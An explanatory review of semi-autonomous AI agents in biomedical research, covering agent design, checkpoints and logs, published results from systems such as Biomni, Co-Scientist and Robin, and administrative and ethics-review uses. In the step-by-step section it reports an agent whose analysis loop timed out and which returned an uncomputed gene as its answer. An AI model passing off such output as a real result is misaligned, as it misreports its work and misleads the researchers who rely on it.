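# Moving biomedical research workflows to semi-autonomous AI agents: requirements and risks

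## What is a semi-autonomous research agent?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning steps, using tools and choosing its next step based on the results. It is built on a language model, a program that responds to text with text or computer code. Other software acts on that output, for instance by searching a database or running an analysis. Laboratories, hospitals and drug companies have begun to give AI agents whole workflows, the sequences of steps, records and decisions that make up a piece of research or administrative work. An agent is semi-autonomous when it carries out several steps unaided and people make the decisions at set points or when the agent asks.

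Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) point out in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* that autonomy normally belongs to humans. They call machines autonomous in a more limited sense, meaning that they can act without external supervision or control. A self-driving car is autonomous in this sense without being aware of anything, and a machine can be more or less autonomous.

### Pipelines, assistants and agents

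Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology*, distinguish agents from conventional pipelines and AI assistants. In a conventional pipeline, researchers set the objective, the order of the tools, their settings and the form of the output in advance. An AI assistant can find papers, write code or interpret a result, but the user usually directs what happens next. An agent takes a broader goal, breaks it into parts, chooses among the resources available to it and adjusts its next step based on the results. A system is therefore an agent if an intermediate result can change what it does next, such as which dataset it uses, which analysis it runs or whether it adds a check, without a person redirecting it. Most software in biomedical laboratories, even sophisticated software, is not an agent by this test.

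A semi-autonomous research agent responds to intermediate results without anyone having written out all the possible branches in advance. This accounts for much of its usefulness and many of the problems it causes. An ordinary script can also respond to intermediate results, for example by dropping low-quality samples and continuing, but someone wrote its branches beforehand and a reviewer can read them.

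Whether a system is an agent doesn't depend on the size or difficulty of its computation. Li and colleagues give the example of PACpAInt, a deep-learning model that infers the molecular type of pancreatic tumours from microscope slides. Of 77 tumours that RNA measurements had placed in one class, 30 turned out to contain regions of another class on other slides. Although this work is demanding, PACpAInt is not an agent, because its developers specified the input, the computation and the possible outputs in advance. A much simpler system with three permitted tools could qualify as one.

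Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) drew a similar contrast between agents and older research software in *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents*. A search engine returns matches for a query but cannot refine the query by reasoning about the results. AlphaFold only predicts protein structures. An agent can use both as tools, so agents tend to build on existing software and seldom replace it.

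Since autumn 2026, US federal documents have used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" to mean AI, under an executive order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September. NIH's notice *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, so the technology it refers to is the same. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that agencies need not revise earlier grants, contracts or regulations.

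### One run, step by step

A small task from *DSGym* (2026), a framework for evaluating and training data-science agents, can illustrate the working cycle. The data are single-cell gene-expression measurements in a large table that shows how active each gene was in each of many cells, with further columns describing every cell. The question is which of three genes, ESR1, FOXA1 or GATA3, has the highest average expression in one cell type (LHS) compared with another (LASP). The cycle comes from *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which describes in unusual detail the data-analysis agent inside the Deep Research system. Because the task and the cycle come from different papers, what follows illustrates how such a run should go.

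The researcher starts the run by giving the agent a question, the data file and some description of what the file contains. These instructions can be very brief. The basic prompts in *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) had only a short description of the task, the location of the dataset and where to save the results. A fuller version added the requirements that mattered most for success.

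The model then plans the task by splitting it into small steps, such as opening the file, listing its columns, finding the one that gives the cell type, selecting the two groups and comparing the averages. For the first step, it writes a few lines of code and a separate program runs them, which is called a tool call. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the model, which writes a new version, up to a fixed number of attempts.

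The result here is a list of column names, including "author_cell_type", "LHS_sub" and "LASP_sub". Deep Research would store this list in what Weidener and colleagues call a knowledge base, which starts empty and grows during the run. It holds rules, which are requirements in the documentation for handling the data, and observations, which may describe the data's structure, give a computed value, or warn about quality.

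The plan now has to change because three columns might hold the cell type, and two of them merely have the right letters in their names. A sensible next step, which wasn't in the original plan, is to look at what all three contain before computing anything. In general, the planner has four options at this point: retry the same step with a reworded goal, move on to the next step, declare the task complete, or stop and report failure.

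In the run that *DSGym* documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 assumed without checking that "LHS_sub" and "LASP_sub" were the two cell types, computed the averages and answered GATA3. The correct labels were in "author_cell_type", which it did not use.

A checkpoint is a point at which the agent must stop until a person approves, corrects or rejects its work. A checkpoint just before the agent calculated the averages would have let someone familiar with the dataset check that the groups were right. Li and colleagues recommend guarding or reviewing this sort of choice, and their examples include quality thresholds for cells and the reference used to label them. They also insist on treating the patient, not the cell, as the unit of inference. Ten thousand cells from one donor are not ten thousand independent observations, so someone reviewing a test of statistical significance would want to know whether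 the agent had counted patients or cells.

The agent's last step is to report its answer in words, with the figures, tables and code behind it. Sometimes it should report that the analysis did not work. In another *DSGym* run, the agent was asked which of the 2,000 most variable genes in a dataset had the strongest donor-specific pattern. It wrote a loop to fit a statistical model to each gene, but the loop ran out of time, and the agent returned the first gene on the list as its answer. Someone who saw only the gene's identifier could not have distinguished that answer from a computed one.

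Deciding how much freedom to give the planner is a design problem. *GenoMAS* (2025) describes a system for gene-expression analysis, and its developers tried six other agents on the same kind of work. Five did not produce complete, valid analyses in preliminary trials, which the developers attributed to a lack of precise control over procedure. The developers had reason to favor their own system, and the models of mid-2025 are now old. But their criticism has some merit, because much of this work consists of steps whose order and settings an agent should not improvise.

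### What surrounds the model

An agent combines a language model with tools the model can call on, such as databases, search engines, specialised prediction models, a program that runs code and, in some systems, laboratory equipment. Developers often divide the work among several agents. Gao and colleagues describe how these may all be the same language model given different instructions. Deep Research has separate agents for planning, data analysis, literature search and checking whether a finding is new.

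Memory carries results from one step to the next. Deep Research keeps a running summary, called the "world state", of the objective, the current hypothesis, the discoveries so far, the methods and the available datasets. Weidener and colleagues prefer this to giving the model the whole conversation, because important findings are hard to pick out of a raw record full of failed attempts and digressions. That seems right, but if the summary omits a caveat, every later cycle works without it.

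Permissions limit what the agent can do. Li and colleagues want the permitted datasets, tools, types of output and external actions specified, and they assign autonomy to individual actions rather than to the whole system. An agent might choose an analysis by itself but need approval before it changes which patients are in the study, contacts an outside service or proposes an experiment. Computer security usually follows the principle of least privilege, which here means giving the agent only the permissions its current task needs.

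Logs preserve the trajectory, the full record of one run's plans, sources, tool calls, intermediate results and final output. Li and colleagues want the log to identify the exact version of each dataset, model and tool, and to keep the code, settings, repeated attempts, unresolved conflicts and every human intervention. This gives each result its provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it. With the trajectory, a reviewer of the GATA3 answer could find the wrong column in a minute or two rather than having to redo the analysis.

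### Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes

Deep Research can run in either mode, which makes it a convenient place to see the difference. The cycle is the same in both. The system plans, runs literature searches and data analyses side by side, updates its hypothesis, takes stock and proposes what to do next. (The first cycle is literature only.)

In semi-autonomous mode, a separate component of the software determines after each cycle whether to carry on or to pause for the researcher, with a default limit of five cycles. Several situations should trigger a pause:

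- findings contradict each other on a point that affects the main hypothesis;
- the research question is ambiguous, or the findings lead away from what the user seems to want;
- the possible next steps are incompatible, so that someone has to choose a direction;
- the same evidence supports competing conclusions;
- the next step is a heavy analysis that the user did not ask for, such as a genome-wide one;
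- the hypothesis has stabilised, or further work would add little.

The researcher can then approve the plan, strike tasks from it, add data or rewrite the objective.

In fully autonomous mode, the system runs for up to twenty cycles by default, with no checkpoints between them. The researcher defines success at the start, and the system works towards it until the planner proposes no further steps or the cycles run out. Weidener and colleagues intend this mode for well-defined objectives.

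In the semi-autonomous mode, the software pauses only when it detects a problem. The GATA3 run would probably not have triggered a pause, because the question was clear, there was one line of work, and nothing contradicted the answer. Li and colleagues envision a different kind of checkpoint, which people specify beforehand. It might stop the agent at any change to the patient group, for example, even if the software has detected no problem. Both arrangements count as semi-autonomous, so a laboratory choosing a system would do well to ask which one it uses.

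Weidener and colleagues report no comparison of research done with and without pauses for human review. They benchmarked only the data-analysis agent, which correctly answered 48.8% of open-ended questions on BixBench, a set of computational-biology problems. That result doesn't measure the value of checkpoints. To support their design, they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped on creation tasks but hurt on decision tasks. Weidener and colleagues reasonably take this as a reason to divide work according to who is good at what, but approving or rejecting an agent's plan is itself a decision, so the finding is weak support for checkpoints at best. All of the paper's authors work for Bio.xyz, the company that makes the system.

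Descriptions of human involvement are often vaguer than this. Li and colleagues ask that reports state who set the goal, approved the data and tools, selected the candidates, did the experiments and interpreted the results. They also ask that reports distinguish routine approval from error corrections, changes of direction and emergency stops. Bench work is a common source of confusion. Robin, for example, proposes experiments and analyses the resulting data, while people carry out the experiments and review the output.

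### The work at stake

Research agents could do far more than analyze data. Hosseini and colleagues list literature review, hypotheses, laboratory experiments, protocols, grant proposals, record keeping and email. The table adds running clinical trials and ethics review, which in the United States is the job of an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on human participants. The table's last column gives examples of decisions that an institution might want to keep for people.

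| Area | Steps an agent might carry out | A decision people might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | Search databases, screen papers, summarise with citations | Which evidence to trust |
| Hypotheses | Propose explanations, look for earlier work | Which idea to pursue |
| Data analysis | Write and run code, check quality, draw figures | Which samples, thresholds and tests to accept |
| Experiments | Draft protocols, operate instruments, analyse results | Whether the experiment is safe and worth doing |
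| Writing | Draft and edit manuscripts, format references | What the authors claim |
| Grants | Draft applications, check them against the call | What to propose, and what to fund |
| Ethics review | Look for missing or inconsistent documents | Whether the study may go ahead |
| Trial operations | Compare records with entry criteria, track paperwork | Whom to enrol, and how to respond to a safety concern |

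Scientists may choose not to hand over a task even when an agent could do it. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that scientists might refuse to fully automate funding and publication decisions because these decisions affect science and society. They suggest that scientists might also refuse to fully automate some entry-level work, such as experiments to identify protein interactions, because students and trainees learn to think critically by doing it.

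## What have agents achieved in biomedical research so far?

Agents have analysed large datasets in a few hours, proposed drugs that had the intended effect on cells in a dish, and written a laboratory protocol that worked at the first attempt. The best-known results come from five systems: Biomni, the Virtual Lab and the virtual biotech, all from Stanford University; Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind; and Robin from the research organisation FutureHouse. None of these demonstrations tested a proposed treatment in patients. Each system's developers also reported its results, and they or other experts usually chose which questions to ask and which proposals to test in the laboratory. This makes it hard to tell how much the agent contributed to a success.

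### How Biomni got its tools

Biomni is a general-purpose agent. A researcher types a request in ordinary language, and Biomni picks software, writes code and returns a report. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Biomni*, explain how they decided what software it should have. They took the 100 most recent papers in each of the 25 subject categories on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. A language model went through these 2,500 papers one at a time and listed the tasks, tools, databases and software that someone would need to repeat the work. People then cut the list down by hand, as *A Research Agent for All Biology* recounts, and experts checked the tools against test cases. Biomni ended up with 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. (The preprint's abstract mentions tens of thousands of papers, which is hard to square with 25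 times 100. The abstract of the later version in *Science*, which Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries* quotes, has "thousands".)

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, by relying on recent papers, they may have missed older methods that are still important but that few people now write about.

Given a request, Biomni first selects the resources that look relevant, then goes through the usual cycle of planning, running code and revising the plan. To search large online databases, it uses a language model to turn a plain-language question into a formal query. A second copy of Biomni's own language model checks each intermediate result and has the step repeated if the procedure looks wrong or the result looks invented. This check is cheap and probably catches some mistakes, but both copies are likely to miss the same errors.

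Most tasks used only a small part of this collection. Different kinds of task averaged 6 to 24 steps, with at most four of the 150 specialised tools and sometimes none. Much of the work ran on software packages familiar to bioinformaticians.

### Biomni compared with experts

Biomni and human experts did about equally well on LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology. On questions that require looking things up in biological databases, Biomni got 74.4% right and the experts 74.7%. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, Biomni got 81.9% and the experts 78.8%. That 3.1-point lead is too small to support Huang and colleagues' description of the sequence result as exceeding human performance. Even if all 315 questions in their test had been about sequences, a score near 80% would have a margin of error of more than four points.

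It did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where it answered 17.3% of 52 biomedical questions correctly, or about nine. The language model without tools scored 6.0%. These scores come from models of early or mid-2025, so the same tools would probably score higher with a current model.

Huang and colleagues also built eight tests that are closer to actual research, such as finding the gene behind a patient's disease or labelling cell types. On average, Biomni did 402.3% better on them than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, working without tools. That number is less impressive than it sounds, because relative gains become very large when the baseline is close to zero. On diagnosing a patient from a full genome, *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports roughly 85% for Biomni and 5% for the model alone, a relative gain of 1,600%. If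 that was one of the eight tests, it accounts for about half of the average. Biomni also beat an agent that could call functions and run code by 43.0%, which is a more informative comparison.

The *Science* paper of July 2026 is broader in scope. According to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, Biomni was tested on more than 400 tasks and matched senior scientists at diagnosing rare diseases, identifying disease-causing genes and finding new uses for existing drugs. A year earlier, Huang and colleagues had conceded that it didn't reach expert level in every category.

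The Biomni paper's best-designed comparison with people covered cloning, which here means inserting a piece of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow. Biomni, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, a trainee with a master's-level background and a postdoctoral researcher with more than five years of cloning experience each wrote complete protocols for ten tasks. Expert reviewers scored the protocols without knowing who had written them. Biomni's averaged around 4.5 out of 5, level with the postdoc's and above the trainee's. The blinding makes this result more convincing than most evidence on research agents. However, the "human expert" was a single postdoc, and another might have done better or worse.

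A scientist then tested one of Biomni's protocols in the laboratory. The task was to insert the DNA for a guide RNA, the molecule that steers the gene-editing protein Cas9 to its target, into a widely used plasmid. Biomni designed the guides, the DNA fragments, the step-by-step instructions and a sequencing test. The scientist followed the instructions exactly and had colonies of bacteria the next day. Both of the colonies sequenced had the correct insert. This is a routine procedure in gene-editing laboratories, and the developers call it a single demonstration, as epocrates notes. It shows that a Biomni protocol can work, but not how often.

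### Forty minutes instead of sixty hours

Accounts of Biomni repeatedly cite its analysis of data from wearable devices. In the preprint's version, a researcher gave it 458 Excel files of glucose and body-temperature readings from 30 people, in mixed formats and with inconsistent labels, and asked whether the data showed any biologically meaningful patterns of heat production. Biomni devised and ran a ten-step analysis. It inferred when people had eaten from spikes in their glucose, compared their temperatures before and after each inferred meal, and wrote a report. It found that people's temperatures rose after eating by an average of 2.19 °C, with a median of 1.10 °C.

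Across individuals, the change in body temperature after a meal ranged from a fall of 0.11 °C to a rise of 15.56 °C. A rise of 15 °C would be fatal, so the value is probably a sensor error. The sensor may have measured skin or air temperature, or the wearer may have taken it off and put it back on. If the average was taken over the 30 participants, this one value added about half a degree to it. Huang and colleagues report the range without comment and emphasise that the agent did the whole analysis with no human curation. The range should have prompted a check before the report, which would have taken someone with basic knowledge of physiology a few minutes.

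The same researcher had Biomni analyse 227 nights of sleep data from ten people. It found that sleep was most efficient on Wednesdays and less efficient on Sundays. Huang and colleagues count this among its "novel insights" and tentatively link it to stress before Monday. But with only ten people and about 32 nights for each day of the week, a pattern like this could easily arise by chance. It's harmless if treated as an idea to test on more people.

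The claim about Biomni's speed comes from Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026), which reports that a user uploaded more than 450 files and Biomni cleaned the data, drew figures and found patterns in 40 minutes. Jure Leskovec, the Stanford computer scientist who is Biomni's senior author, estimates that a person would have needed 60 hours or more, but no one was timed doing the work. The files included data on food intake and physical activity, and the user simply asked for interesting and plausible hypotheses, so this may not be the same run as the one in the preprint.

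His estimate could be right, because cleaning 450 inconsistent spreadsheets is slow, miserable work. But the comparison leaves out the time needed to check the output. If a researcher had spent eight hours checking it, the advantage would have shrunk from ninetyfold to about sevenfold, which is still large, and the researcher would probably have noticed the impossible temperature.

In a harder test, a scientist gave Biomni detailed instructions and a published dataset with measurements from 336,162 cell nuclei of the developing human skeleton, and asked it to find which proteins switch genes on and off in each type of skeletal cell. Biomni worked for just over five hours, fixed several of its own coding errors and kept its code, figures and logs in an orderly folder. It recovered relationships that biologists already knew, which suggests the analysis was sound. It also identified three regulators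 as unexpectedly active, although one of them, PBX1, is already well established in skeletal development. The other two are hypotheses that still need to be tested experimentally.

Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 scientists gave Biomni 100,000 workflows in its first nine months. The average of about seven each suggests that many people tried it and fewer relied on it. These figures indicate demand but don't measure accuracy. The developers also have a commercial interest in Biomni, which they spun out in September 2025 into a company now called Phylo. Kexin Huang leads the company, and Leskovec is a scientific co-founder.

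### Drug candidates that worked on cells

*Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and Robin on the same day in May 2026. Both systems had proposed drugs that people then tested on living cells, which is a harder test than a benchmark.

In Co-Scientist, some agents propose hypotheses and others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in debates and rates them much as chess players are rated, raising a hypothesis's rating when it wins and lowering it when it loses. Further rounds refine the hypotheses that do well. The ratings reflect how well hypotheses hold up in argument between language models, but only experiments can show which are true. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the system as a partner for researchers. It ran on Gemini 2.0, as Nature Asia notes, which Google had replaced long before the paper came out.

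In the leukaemia study, Google's researchers asked for approved drugs that might also work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts then selected the most promising proposals. *Eye on AI*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that three of the five drugs tested in the laboratory were active against leukaemia cells. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* adds that the successful drugs killed leukaemia cells selectively and at clinically relevant concentrations. The concentration matters because many chemicals kill cancer cells at a high enough dose.

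Three successes out of five is a good proportion, but the sample is very small. Even if the five drugs were a random sample of Co-Scientist's proposals, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 15% and 95%. But experts chose the five drugs, so the result reflects both Co-Scientist's performance and theirs. Separating the two would require a comparison group, such as drugs that equally good experts had chosen without Co-Scientist, tested on the same cells by people who didn't know which list each drug came from.

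Co-Scientist also ranked possible epigenetic drug targets for liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Epigenetic targets help control which genes are active. Experiments in organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from human liver cells, confirmed activity against fibrosis.

FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Starting from a general question about the causes of the disease, Robin suggested getting cells in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer at the back of the eye, to engulf and clear away more debris (phagocytosis). It then proposed drugs that might do this. Experts judged which ideas were most feasible, and people did the bench work.

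Ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use for other purposes, increased phagocytosis as predicted. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and its analysis of the data identified the gene ABCA1 as a possible part of the mechanism. A second drug, KL001, also increased phagocytosis. FutureHouse (2025) states that KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm, had never been used in humans or proposed for this disease. The tests used primary human cells, which come from human tissue rather than a long-established laboratory line.

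However, making cells in a dish clear more debris does not show that a treatment would preserve patients' sight. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) fairly describes the two systems' ideas as plausible proposals that hold up "at least in preliminary laboratory experiments".

FutureHouse's researchers estimate that getting from a question to an experiment ready to start took less than two hours with Robin, compared with more than 300 without it. The 300-hour figure, like Biomni's 60 hours, is an estimate. The comparison also leaves out the slow part of drug research, which begins with the experiment itself.

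Critics on social media called Robin's main idea obvious in retrospect. FutureHouse's team replied, in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that to their knowledge no other group had proposed ripasudil's class of drugs for dry macular degeneration, and that they would have struggled to reach the hypothesis without their agents. They conceded that it wasn't a "move 37", a reference to the move with which AlphaGo surprised a Go champion in 2016. Both sides could be right, since many useful ideas in drug repurposing look obvious once someone has connected two bodies of literature. Agents should be good at making such connections because they can read so many papers.

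Scripps AI Enablement credits Robin with all the hypotheses, analyses and figures in the main text of the Robin paper. But AACR reports that, according to the FutureHouse team, Robin couldn't write experimental protocols as precisely as the team wanted, and Finch, its data-analysis agent, needed very precise prompts from experts in the field. An expert who writes such a prompt has already made many of the analytical decisions.

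### A virtual laboratory and a virtual company

James Zou, a professor of biomedical data science at Stanford, assigns agents roles such as biochemist or chief executive and has them debate scientific questions with one another (interview in Armitage, 2026, *Agentic AI in biomedical research*). His group uses agents at almost every stage of its work, from refining project ideas to reviewing manuscripts before submission.

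In the Virtual Lab, one of these systems, agents designed nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against the virus that causes COVID-19. People guided the agents, and the designs were then tested in laboratory experiments. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, sees the main contribution in how the work was organised, with different agents responsible for design, criticism and selection before anyone did an experiment. Ahn considers this a plausible model for the near future, with agents taking part in a process that people supervise.

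The virtual biotech, described in *Science* on 17 September 2026, is far larger, with some 37,000 agents. Its first task was to look for features of drug targets (the molecules drugs act on, usually proteins) that predict whether a drug will succeed. Business Today reports that the researchers assigned individual agents to particular clinical trials, and each agent retrieved the safety and effectiveness results and analysed related molecular data. Together the agents catalogued about 50,000 trials in less than a week, which the Stanford researchers say could take human teams years.

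The two features that stood out were cell-type specificity, meaning that the target is concentrated in a particular type of cell, and bimodality, meaning that the gene tends to be either on or off rather than partly active. Drugs aimed at targets with both features were 40% more likely to move from Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, to Phase 2. They were also 48% more likely to reach the market and had 32% fewer adverse events. These are relative figures, so if one in ten drugs with broader targets reached the market, about one in seven drugs with both features would.

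The association is biologically plausible, since a drug whose target exists in only one type of cell can do harm in fewer places. But it comes from historical records, and companies don't choose targets at random. Specific targets may attract better-funded programmes or be more common in diseases where approval is easier, although the pattern appeared across cancer and brain, heart, kidney and lung conditions. Random misreadings of trial reports would mostly weaken such an association, but a systematic error could create one, for example if the model recognised a famous successful drug and interpreted its early trials more favourably. Comparing a random sample of the agents' entries with entries made by people who didn't know the drugs' names would do much to show whether this happened.

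### Does a later drug confirm an earlier proposal?

The researchers then asked the virtual biotech to design a therapy. The agents focused on B7-H3, a protein associated with lung cancer, and found high levels of it in fibroblasts, the connective-tissue cells around tumours. They concluded that these fibroblasts were suppressing the immune response to the tumour, and proposed an antibody-drug conjugate, in which an antibody binds to cells that carry B7-H3 and delivers a toxic drug to them.

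The system used only information from before January 2025. According to Business Today, an established drug company independently developed the same broad strategy in August 2025, and its therapy later received the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) breakthrough designation, which speeds up the development of promising drugs. The Stanford team calls this independent validation.

This is weak validation, mainly because companies were giving B7-H3 conjugates to patients years before the January 2025 cutoff. Daiichi Sankyo began the first trial of one such drug, ifinatamab deruxtecan, in 2019, and in August 2025 the FDA gave it a breakthrough designation for a form of small-cell lung cancer. If the Stanford team means this drug, the strategy was public long before the cutoff. The virtual biotech could have found it in the literature, or even among the trials its own agents had catalogued.

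Even if the strategy had been unknown in January 2025, restricting what an agent can look up doesn't remove what its language model learned in training. A model trained on text from late 2025 may have absorbed news of the drug's success. Instructing it to ignore anything after a certain date doesn't solve this, because neither the model nor the researcher can identify which training text made one protein seem more promising than another. To avoid the problem, researchers can use a model whose training ended before the event, or record the prediction and wait for the outcome.

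One match is also weak evidence unless we know how many targets the agents proposed. If a system proposes fifty targets and companies are already pursuing hundreds in the same field, at least one will match. The FDA grants a breakthrough designation when early clinical evidence suggests that a drug may improve substantially on existing treatments. It doesn't assess whether fibroblasts suppress the immune response, which was the more distinctive part of the agents' reasoning.

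Co-Scientist provides a better retrospective test. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the finding. When given the problem, Co-Scientist proposed the same mechanism. The unpublished finding could not have been in its model's training data, although earlier work on the same question may have contained strong hints. Ahn values the example because it shows an agent reasoning from a puzzle to an explanation, but warns against treating it as an independent discovery. People had defined the problem and done the experiments that confirmed the answer.

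### How reviewers judge the evidence

Ahn's June 2026 review finds that the evidence on agents is uneven and is strongest for narrow tasks. In one study of clinical calculations, for example, giving GPT-based agents purpose-built calculators cut incorrect responses from 64% to 4.8%. Many of the claims about systems that attempt whole research workflows rest on preprints, narrow benchmarks or demonstrations in a single field.

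Ahn balances the demonstrations with results from the BixBench benchmark, on which Deep Research scored 48.8%. Two language models from 2024 scored only about 15% to 21% on its open-ended questions. This is fast progress, but a recent agent built for this kind of analysis was still wrong about half the time on problems with known answers.

Part of Ahn's criticism is out of date, because the review classes Biomni as a preprint and *Science* published it three weeks later. But peer review doesn't supply a missing comparison group. Ahn's central request, which still stands, is for independent experts to assess these systems and for experiments that separate what the agent contributed from what people contributed by selecting and curating its output. The leukaemia drugs are one result that needs such an experiment.

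*Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of agents that work with tissue images and related data, points out that the breadth of Biomni, a general-purpose agent, does not establish depth in pathology. It also notes that the Biomni study did not follow a group of pathology patients forward in time. According to the review, restricting a specialist agent's tasks and tools can make it easier to validate but does not guarantee that it will be more accurate.

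The developers mostly agree about the agents' limits. Google's researchers say the underlying models are inherently prone to factual errors and hallucination, the confident invention of false statements. Biomni's developers warn that it can produce plausible but wrong output, which a scientist has to verify. Zou also says that experts need to check agents' output and test it in a real laboratory. He adds that agents can't yet work in the physical world, which is true of his own systems, though a few groups have connected agents to robot-run laboratories.

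Leskovec defends Biomni by arguing that the obstacle in biomedical science is "not intelligence or ideas; it is mechanics", meaning the laborious work of reading, cleaning data and writing code. On this view, the evidence would have to show that Biomni does the tedious parts faster without making them worse, not that it makes discoveries people couldn't make. Speeding up this work is a reasonable aim, and much easier to test than originality. Evaluators could give the same messy dataset to researchers with and without the agent, count the hours they spend, including checking, and have someone else look for errors. The cloning study came close to this design, with ten tasks and two people.

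Zou's group plans laboratory tests of other targets that the virtual biotech identified. Publishing the full list before the experiments begin would make the failures as informative as the successes.

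## Which administrative and clinical-trial tasks can agents take over?

Agents are best suited to administrative tasks where written rules determine the right answer and a person can correct a mistake before anyone acts on it. Examples include finding a missing document in an ethics application and reminding a hospital about overdue trial paperwork. In most current uses, the software only points out possible problems, and a person still does the work.

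Administration is a popular candidate for the first handover to agents because there is a lot of it, much of it is dull, and most of the rules are written down. Ruediger, MacDougall and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Adoption in Research Administration at Emerging Research Institutions* that US federal agencies have issued more than 200 new or revised policies on administering research funds in the past ten years. Handing it over also seems safe, since a badly completed form doesn't physically harm anyone.

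But some of these forms affect what happens to people. Suppose a trial's protocol allows researchers to keep leftover blood for genetic studies, but the consent form doesn't mention this. If an agent checks the form and misses the omission, hundreds of people may give blood for research they never agreed to, and correcting the form later won't undo that.

Some trials exclude people with poor kidney function because the kidneys clear the drug. If an agent screening patients for such a trial treats a missing kidney test as a normal one, it will propose patients whom the drug could harm. A doctor normally confirms eligibility before enrolment and would probably catch this. It is harder to catch an agent wrongly ruling a patient out, because nobody may look at that record again. A task's risk therefore depends less on whether it is administrative than on who acts on the output and whether anyone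 would notice a mistake.

### University research offices

Ruediger and colleagues report on two workshops that Ithaka S+R, a nonprofit research organisation, held with two universities in September and December 2025. The 63 participants came from 26 institutions in the New York region and Southern California. The study focuses on universities that receive a small share of federal research money and often have few administrative staff.

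Participants most often used AI to flag high-risk items for human review. Some used it to identify grant proposals that would need ethics review or new laboratory space. A few compliance officers used it to flag expenses that might break a funder's rules, and one participant described using it to look for problematic wording in contracts. Several used it to find academics who could join a multidisciplinary application. Panellists also suggested evaluating it for matching researchers to funding calls. Matching is a reasonable place to start because a poor match wastes little time, although funders have their own rules on using AI to write the resulting application.

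Few of these uses seem to involve an agent. Most sound like a single pass over a document.

In the cases that participants described, staff still read the documents line by line. Ithaka S+R therefore concludes that AI can make oversight more effective without necessarily making it more efficient. Reading everything is fairly safe, because a person can catch what the AI misses, but it saves little time. Staff save much more time when they read only the flagged items, but then any problem the AI misses gets through. The risk of using a tool therefore depends on whether staff still read everything, as well as on the tool's error rate.

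The study's only figure for time saved comes from the University of California San Diego, where automating the redlining (marking up proposed changes) of non-disclosure agreements cut drafting time by roughly 70%. This figure is self-reported and does not measure accuracy. Non-disclosure agreements also tend to be short and similar, so a research contract with unusual terms on patents or publication would be a harder test.

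UC San Diego is further along than most institutions. Its staff have had TritonGPT, an AI platform built around the university's policies, since 2023, and other institutions can now subscribe to it. The University of Idaho is leading development of an open-source alternative called the Vandalizer. At Southern Utah University, a much smaller institution, AI use depends on a few individuals, and the main example was a budget report that automatically flags high-risk spending. Many other participants were trying out tools on their own, without an institutional plan.

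Many participants doubted that current tools were accurate enough for legal, ethical and financial work. Their own records could also cause errors. Some described their institution's data as fragmented, and others had policies that contradicted one another or changed so often that an AI tool might read an old version and give a wrong answer even if it followed that version correctly. Participants also worried about exposing confidential data to vendors, some of which add AI features to existing products unexpectedly. Some offices had moved sensitive work from the cloud to their own machines for this reason.

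They expected significant up-front costs, but the study gives no dollar figure. Panellists said the tool is often the cheapest part, and that the expertise to use it responsibly costs more. An office also has to find time to organise its data, test the tool and make sure the vendor doesn't keep what staff upload. Most of the people who would do this work are already overstretched. Ruediger and colleagues consider the return on the investment unclear so far.

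These experiences come from attendees of a workshop about AI. They show which uses exist, but not how common or accurate those uses are.

### An agent pre-checks an ethics application

Preparing an application for an institutional review board involves a lot of checking that doesn't require ethical judgement. For example, a research office might receive the protocol, consent form, recruitment leaflet and investigators' training certificates for a trial comparing a new blood-pressure drug with a placebo. It could let an agent read these files and the board's checklist, but not change or send anything.

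The agent compares the files with the checklist and finds that one certificate has expired. It then extracts the same facts from each document and finds that the protocol lists six clinic visits but the consent form lists only five. It checks the missing visit and finds that it includes a blood sample for future genetic research, which the consent form doesn't mention. The agent lists each problem with the page number and exact wording, then stops so that a member of staff can decide what to send back to the researchers.

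| Part of the application | What the agent can settle by rule | What the committee must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Consent form | Whether the required statements are there | Whether participants are likely to understand it |
| Procedures and risks | Whether the form lists every procedure in the protocol | Whether the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits |
| Placebo | Whether the form discloses it | Whether it is acceptable to leave people without treatment |
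| Eligibility | Whether the criteria match across documents | Whether it is fair to exclude a group |
| Payment | Whether the amounts match | Whether the sum could pressure people to take part |
| Data | Whether the form states who will have access | Whether the privacy protections are adequate |

Some of the items in the middle column don't need a language model. For example, US rules require the consent forms of many drug trials to include a notice about the ClinicalTrials.gov registry in exact wording, which ordinary software can search for. Other items have a definite answer that the agent may still miss, for instance if the consent form mentions future research only in a paragraph about laboratory procedures.

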